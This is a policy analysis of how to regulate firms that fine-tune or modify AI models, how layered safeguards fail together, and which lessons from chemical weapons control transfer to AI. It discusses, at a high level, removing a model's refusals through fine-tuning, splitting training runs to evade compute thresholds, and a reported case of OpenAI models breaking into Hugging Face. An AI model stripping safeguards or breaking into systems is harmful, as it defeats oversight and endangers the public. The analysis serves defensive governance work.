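Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with firms that fine-tune or otherwise modify someone else's model. Regulators can place duties on these firms, require the original developer to reduce the risks of modification, or pass no new rules and rely on negligence law and voluntary guidance.

Direct duties on downstream firms let a regulator act against the firm that created the danger. But they would bring a large and varied group of companies under regulation, including many start-ups that can't easily afford to comply. These companies may not know they have done anything risky, because fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

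Williams and colleagues would therefore place any direct duties only on firms that modify an already regulated model. A firm would be covered if it knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards, or had another reason to believe its changes could create an unacceptable risk. It would have to register, then show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken steps to reduce the risk.

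The original developer can also check who wants to fine-tune its model, restrict some changes and monitor the results. When it tests the model, it can leave a safety margin, assuming that someone will improve the model later. The margin may have to be large, because in one study that Williams and colleagues cite, most improvements made after training helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. With such an improvement, a model trained with 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could perform like one trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold in the American state laws.

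Upstream duties also have drawbacks. A developer might ban useful modifications or monitor its customers too closely. If the law covered only the parent company, a developer could also evade a ban on training with certain data by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning. Many of the possible duties are impractical for open-weight models.

Adding no new rules is the cheapest option, and voluntary guidance would let regulators test requirements before making them compulsory. But many small firms might ignore the guidance, and a victim might be unable to prove that a particular modification caused the harm.

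Williams and colleagues expect duties on upstream developers to be necessary. These developers have more resources, and several already take some of these precautions. Regulating them would also avoid having to regulate thousands more companies. The paper recommends issuing guidance for everyone, covering modification risks in any rules for upstream developers, and regulating downstream developers directly only if modified models still cause enough harm.

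Waiting for evidence of harm isn't sensible when the first evidence could be a mass killing, though it is for most risks. Regulators could watch for earlier signs, such as modified models that give dangerous answers in tests. Registration could reach a company that published a model with its refusals removed, but it wouldn't reach someone who removed them secretly to plan an attack.

### The EU's one-third rule

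The EU's AI Act doesn't specify who is responsible for a model after someone modifies it, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this gap by assigning a developer's duties to any firm whose modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes a significant change if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, the firm's duties cover only the modification, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*.

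For a model trained with 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute would take 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thirty-third of that threshold, so a firm could remove a model's refusals and stay far below it. The Commission assesses modifications case by case (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025), so it could still decide that the change was significant, but it would have to learn about the change first. For misuse, a test of whether someone has weakened the safeguards, like the one Williams and colleagues suggest, is more suitable than a compute threshold.

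If a downstream firm doesn't know how much compute the original developer used, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the Commission expects few firms to cross the cutoff at first, but more in future.

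### How much does another control add?

Suppose a model's own safeguards miss 20% of malicious requests, and a downstream firm's filter also misses 20%. If their failures are independent, only 4% of requests (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. If the same requests fool both, 20% get through and the filter adds nothing. In general,

share that passes both = share that passes the safeguards × share of those that also passes the filter

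The filter's average performance matters less than its performance on requests that have already got past the safeguards. If the downstream firm designs its filter around the model's known weaknesses, the total can fall below 4%.

Because attackers differ in skill, separate controls tend to fail against the same people. Suppose 80% of attackers are novices, who get past any given control 5% of the time, and 20% are experts, who get past it 80% of the time. Each control misses 20% of attackers overall, but most of those are experts, who will probably get past the next control too.

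| Number of controls | Missed if failures are independent | Missed with novices and experts | Missed if the same attempts pass every control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 13% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10% | 20% |

Two controls can also fail together because they share a component. If the downstream firm builds its filter from the same model it is trying to protect, a phrase that gets past the model may also get past the filter. If an AI developer and a DNA supplier rely on the same evidence, such as a business registration, one forgery may get past both. A single act, such as downloading an open-weight model, can also defeat several controls at once.

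Controls that examine different things are less likely to fail together. A DNA supplier checks the sequence and the customer, so wording that fools a chatbot won't help get an order approved. But such a control adds little protection if the other company weakens its own controls in response. If the developer removed its safeguards because the downstream firm had a filter, the share of malicious requests getting through would go back up to 20%.

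Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 4% chance of success, someone who tries 20 times has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. But if each blocked attempt has a 10% chance of leading to an arrest, even an attacker who never gives up has only about a 29% chance of succeeding before being arrested. This only works if the company that blocks an attempt reports it.

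### What companies need to tell one another

A downstream firm needs to know what the developer tested, which weaknesses it found and which modifications might be dangerous. It also needs to know when the developer changes the model, because a filter designed for one version may not work as well on the next. The developer needs to hear about incidents involving modified versions, since the same weakness may affect its other customers. Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance covering most of these exchanges, and suggest that developers warn a firm if its changes seem to have made a model riskier.

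EU law already requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to firms that build on them. Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that these firms now have a dedicated channel to complain to the EU's AI Office if a developer fails to meet its duties. This is useful because a small firm may have little power to demand information from a large supplier. The AI Office can also request information itself. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August 2026.

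Regulators may still hear about incidents too late. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, it is unclear how far the Act's duty to report serious incidents extends, because its definition of an incident focuses on AI systems rather than the models inside them. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by counting serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as incidents.

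Engler (2022), in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, proposes requiring developers that sell models for high-risk uses such as hiring, medicine and education to hand over not just documents but the model itself, along with information about its data and training. Downstream firms could then test the model thoroughly inside their own products. Some tests are impossible through an API, and others are expensive because the developer charges for the amount of data processed. A firm that received the model would take full responsibility for how it used it.

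This could make hiring or medical software safer, but Engler concedes that it would do nothing to prevent malicious use and would probably make it slightly worse. Every copy of the weights is another target for thieves. If 50 firms each held a copy and had a 1% chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 40%. Putting all the responsibility on downstream firms could also give developers the opportunity to cut back that Laufer and colleagues describe.

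If a model could help someone make a weapon, its developer could keep the weights and let downstream firms test the model for free on the developer's servers. This would remove the cost barrier to testing without creating more copies of the model. The firms couldn't inspect or alter the weights, so independent evaluators working at the developer would have to run the tests that require this and share the results with the firms.

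## Which lessons from chemical control transfer to AI, and where does the analogy break?

Most writers who recommend chemical control as a model for AI mean the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty between governments, rather than the rules for shops and exporters. They worry mainly about a government or large company building dangerous AI, so they borrow the treaty's declarations and inspections. The EU's rules on explosives precursors get much less attention, but they might be more useful to someone more worried about a small group of attackers.

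### Who has drawn the comparison

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues studied the Chemical Weapons Convention and four other security arrangements to learn what makes governments join and comply. They put inspection first, because a secret Soviet programme employing over 50,000 people went undetected under the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. They also noted that the OPCW gives governments a reason to join by supporting peaceful chemistry and training specialists. Its Executive Council reserves some seats for the countries with the most advanced chemical industries in each region. An AI agency could likewise share useful applications and guarantee seats to the leading AI powers.

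*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* borrows more directly from the Chemical Weapons Convention, treating computing power as the precursor of dangerous AI. Governments would declare data centres as they now declare chemical plants, and could request challenge inspections of sites they suspected of exceeding a limit. The paper also goes beyond the Convention by proposing quotas on chip production and chips that stop working if a regulator revokes their licence. Its aim is to let governments halt large training runs altogether.

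Others prefer the nuclear precedent. Belfield chose it because frontier training is detectable, measurable and concentrated in a few companies, and mentioned the OPCW only as a further example. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a ban on large training runs and some AI research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares AI chips to both enriched uranium and chemical precursors.

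In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) think the nuclear comparison misleads more than it helps. A country can run a nuclear power station without the steps unique to making a bomb, so a treaty can allow one and forbid the other, but no setting separates a helpful AI model from a harmful one. They would rather have governments agree on how to behave and require developers to assess risks before release, as biologists do for research on dangerous pathogens. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) also compare military AI to biological weapons, because states can develop it on civilian hardware and the major powers resist binding rules.

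No precedent fits AI in every respect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a comparison of AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering that reached the same conclusion. It therefore makes more sense to test whether each method of chemical control would work for AI than to accept or reject the whole analogy.

### Testing the methods

| Chemical method | AI counterpart | Does it transfer? |
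|---|---|---|
| A ban based on purpose, behind the lists | A ban on adapting or supplying any model for a mass attack | Yes, but purpose is harder to prove |
| Tiers that weigh danger against legitimate use | Tiers of abilities, with stricter access to the most dangerous | Yes, while a company hosts the model |
| Listing families | Covering every model derived from a covered one | Partly |
| Quantity thresholds | Limits on chips or training compute | Better for chips than for compute |
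| Reports of suspicious transactions | Reports from developers and cloud companies | Yes |
| Inspections that protect trade secrets | Limited access to data centres and models | Within a country, but not yet between rivals |
| A standing procedure for updates | A regulator that can change thresholds and tests | Yes, if it is much faster |

The general purpose criterion, a ban based on purpose, already covers someone who uses AI to make a chemical weapon. An AI version would make it a crime to adapt or supply any model for a mass attack, however little compute its training took. Standfield recommends a similar approach for outer space, where almost any object could damage another and critics say nobody can define a space weapon. A treaty could avoid having to define one by banning intentional damage.

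Violations of the ban would be harder to prove for AI. An oversized stock of a precursor is suspicious, but one copy of a model is enough for any purpose, so having a copy is not evidence of misuse. Prosecutors would need other evidence, such as signs that someone with no connection to biology had removed a model's refusals and trained it on pathogen data. The ban is still worth having because it would cover models that every threshold missed.

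**Tiers** transfer well if they apply to abilities instead of whole models. The same model can explain how vaccines work, which millions of people might ask about, and troubleshoot work on a deadly virus, which very few people need. Strict rules for the whole model would burden the millions asking about vaccines, while loose rules would let anyone get help with the virus. Developers that relax their biology safeguards for vetted scientists already use a private version of tiers. A public version would need estimates of how much each ability would help someone cause harm and how many people need it for legitimate purposes.

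Once a developer publishes the weights, users get every tier at once, so a regulator has to judge the model by its most dangerous ability. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests an international agreement against publishing the weights of models that match expert virologists. Such an agreement would resemble Schedule 1, which sets strict rules for chemicals with little peaceful use.

Drug regulators list the chemical relatives of a known precursor because traffickers will probably try them next. An AI model's relatives are the models that people derive from it. Besides fine-tuning and distillation, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes two other ways around a compute threshold: enlarging a model after its initial training, and letting a finished model use more computing power for each answer. A law could cover any model derived from a covered model. This would include many fine-tuned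 and distilled models, but not a small model that improved without being derived from a covered one.

A chemist can tell from a molecule's structure whether it belongs to a listed family, but regulators have no equally reliable test of a model's ancestry. People can also remove or forge the records that accompany an open-weight model, so a rule based on ancestry would work mainly for companies that keep honest records.

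Quantity thresholds stay useful for longer with chemicals than with AI. A tonne of a precursor can make about as much of a weapon today as in 1993, but the same amount of compute produces a more capable model as training methods improve. Chips improve too, but regulators can count them, and they can't be copied like files.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would limit both training runs and chips. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². It would also forbid clusters of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the lower training threshold and about five years to reach the upper one. The limit on chips would therefore slow down anyone who secretly tried to exceed the limit on training.

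Such low thresholds would burden honest users, including many universities and small companies, since sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could also divide a training run among several cloud companies. Training BLOOM, an open language model, took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which someone could in theory have disguised as 58 runs of 10²² FLOP. Cloud companies would have to compare records to notice.

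**Reporting suspicious transactions** is probably the most useful lesson for preventing catastrophic misuse, and one of the cheapest. A company that hosts a model sees its customers' activity, as a shop sees its customers' purchases. OpenAI already requires its biology customers to report suspected misuse to it. A law could require companies to report serious cases to a government office, which could notice if the same person had approached several companies.

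Banks may be a better model for AI companies than chemical shops, because banks also monitor millions of customers and look for people who split large transactions into small ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses a proposal to copy the Financial Action Task Force, whose member countries agree on standards against money laundering and review one another's compliance. A similar body for AI would let countries coordinate without a formal treaty.

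Companies would need to know what to report. OPCW (2025) asked its AI working group which red flags could reveal misuse, and the list of signs the group later recommended would be a good start. A trained reviewer should look at each case before the company reports it, because most people flagged by an automated filter are honest.

**Inspections that protect trade secrets.** Managed access lets chemical companies hide their trade secrets from inspectors. The AI equivalent would be a record that proves a training run stayed below a limit and reveals nothing else. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls this property filterability and considers it unproven against a hostile government. Even total usage figures could reveal how often a company runs experiments or how reliable its chips are, and better AI would help a rival infer more from the same figures.

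This can become a vicious circle, because a country that fears spying provides less data, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to demand access. Daley writes that in 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed did not ban underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspections.

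A national regulator has an easier task, because it can bind its inspectors to secrecy and punish leaks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that the chip features needed for a treaty would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough.

**A standing procedure for updates.** Clapham and Hotchkiss (2025), two OPCW staff members, describe how the organisation monitors new science to keep the treaty robust. But adding Novichoks to the schedules took about 20 months from the first proposal. If AI training becomes six times as efficient each year, it becomes about 20 times as efficient over those 20 months.

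*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that an expert panel regularly revise the compute threshold, using broad capability tests to detect when models achieve the same performance with less compute. It notes that the European Commission can already update the EU's threshold without the full legislative process. An international body would also need to prevent one member from blocking changes. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates countries' export controls on arms and dual-use goods, decides by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has used its position to impede updates to the control lists.

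### Where the analogy breaks

An attacker uses up a chemical but can copy a model any number of times. Much of chemical control depends on the fact that chemicals can't be copied. Police can seize a shipment and leave the buyer with nothing, and an inspector can look for a missing tonne. If a thief copies a model's weights, the original is still there, so nothing seems to be missing. Project Ploughshares' *The dilemma of dual-use AI* quotes a warning that software can easily leak or be stolen over the internet.

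Very large models are a partial exception. Their weights can take up terabytes, which may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to detect, and running them takes expensive hardware. This strengthens the case for guarding the weights before release, but doesn't help with small models or those already published.

A list of forbidden AI abilities can't give a customs officer or a court the certainty that a list of chemicals can. Sarin is the same substance in every laboratory, but a model's ability to help with a weapon is a matter of degree, and any assessment of it depends on the user's skill, the tester's effort and how much help counts as dangerous.

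Chemical law sets some numerical limits, such as the 12% concentration limit on hydrogen peroxide. An AI law could similarly set a maximum score on a standard test. But laboratories can measure concentration quickly and agree on the result. The Active Site trial took weeks and still left it unclear whether AI helped novices with laboratory work.

**Breadth of use.** A shop that asks why a customer wants concentrated peroxide may learn something useful from the answer. Asking why someone wants an AI model is much less useful, because almost everyone has a legitimate reason. Klyman and Piliero observe that a system that helps scientists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Such broad use undermines checks on everyone who uses a model, but not checks on people who want a rarely needed ability, such as detailed help with a dangerous virus. Chemical controls sometimes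 face the same problem, since the Convention has no good way to screen buyers of chlorine.

Chemical production requires equipment and deliveries, and it can leave residues that inspectors sample later. Training a frontier model also leaves physical traces, because it requires a conspicuous building with a large power supply. Daley places AI between missile silos, which are easy to observe, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter could make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. One data centre can likewise serve businesses, scientists and the military.

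A finished computation leaves no chemical residue, so inspectors who arrive afterwards depend on records. Tamper-evident logs could partly replace samples at large data centres. They would be less useful if developers spread training across many sites. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters using chips on different continents, although it is unclear whether this method can keep pace with the growing scale of frontier training. Fine-tuning a small model or asking it for help leaves even less evidence for an outsider to see.

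**Competition between states.** By the time most governments banned chemical weapons, they had little military interest in them, whereas the United States and China both see AI as a source of power. The Convention also came at a good time for arms control. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. The 1990s produced 17 new agreements with independent verification, but the 2000s produced none. Wan and colleagues think verification requires mutual trust when both sides are very vulnerable.

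That trust is scarce now. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) assert that China wants international AI controls because it intends to cheat and gain an advantage. This claim about motives is hard to test, but much weaker suspicions could prevent a treaty. A treaty can also fail after governments sign it. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, writes that the OPCW suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria blocked tougher action at the UN Security Council.

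Rival states can cooperate more easily on stopping terrorists than on limiting their armies. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of self-preservation. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an American programme helped secure its uranium and chemical weapons. Neither the United States nor China would benefit if a terrorist used a published model to make a virus. They may still disagree about which models are too dangerous to publish, but each can impose customer checks and reporting duties at home without waiting for the other.

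**Industry support.** Chemical companies could accept a ban on chemical weapons because they made their money from other products. Standfield explains that the treaty's drafters regularly consulted the companies and limited inspections to meet their concerns. AI rules can restrict a developer's main product, so its objections may be harder to satisfy. Companies also dominate AI development. According to Klyman and Piliero, they built 51 notable models in 2023, while governments built two.

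Chemical control depends on honest reporting from industry, and regulators would lose much of it without industry support. Some leading AI companies have called for laws on testing and auditing, and their support may grow if the rules protect their secrets and bind their competitors too. A company whose business depends on publishing model weights has more to lose from such rules, so support from companies that host their models doesn't mean the whole industry agrees.

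### What is AI's precursor?

In AI, the closest counterpart to a chemical precursor could be the chips, the model or the hazardous training data. Each choice puts the main control at a different point in the chain.

| Candidate | Closest chemical equivalent | Where control would fall | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Production equipment | Chip makers, exporters and data centres | Misuse of existing models |
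| Model | A versatile product that an attacker can misuse | Developers, and companies that host models | Copies already in circulation |
| Hazardous data | An ingredient that becomes part of the product | Laboratories, databases and developers' training data | Data already public, or that a model finds later |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* and *Superintelligence Strategy* both treat computing power ("compute") as AI's equivalent of a chemical precursor. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites a correlation of over 95% between training compute and performance on standard tests, and compares compute to the nuclear material in a bomb, the amount of which influences the size of the explosion. Chips are also physical objects that few companies can make, so regulators can track them.

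A precursor becomes part of the product or gets used up in making it, but a chip can train one model after another. In that respect, chips are more like the reactors and pumps on the Australia Group's lists. Controls on chips could stop a government or company from training a dangerous model, but they could not stop a person with a phone from misusing an existing one.

Someone who wants to misuse AI must obtain a model, much as a chemical attacker must obtain a precursor. Treating the model as the precursor moves control to the developer, which can vet customers and guard the weights. The comparison is loose because a model only provides knowledge or carries out tasks on a computer, so someone planning a chemical attack would still need the actual chemicals.

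Hazardous data are, in one respect, the closest match to the chemicals that drug law controls most strictly. Those chemicals form the core of a drug molecule, and data about dangerous pathogens help to form a model's dangerous abilities. Few honest people need to train a model on such data, so checks on access to the data would inconvenience fewer people than checks on all users of the model. The main controls would then apply to the laboratories and databases that hold the data, and to developers choosing what to train on.

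The *Deep Ignorance* experiments suggest that leaving hazardous data out of training can make even an open-weight model safer. However, people can copy data as easily as weights, and much of the relevant biology is already public. The approach also works less well against cyberattacks, because a model can learn to find software flaws from ordinary code, which developers can't leave out without making the model much worse at programming. So for cyberattacks, the nearest thing to a precursor is the model itself.
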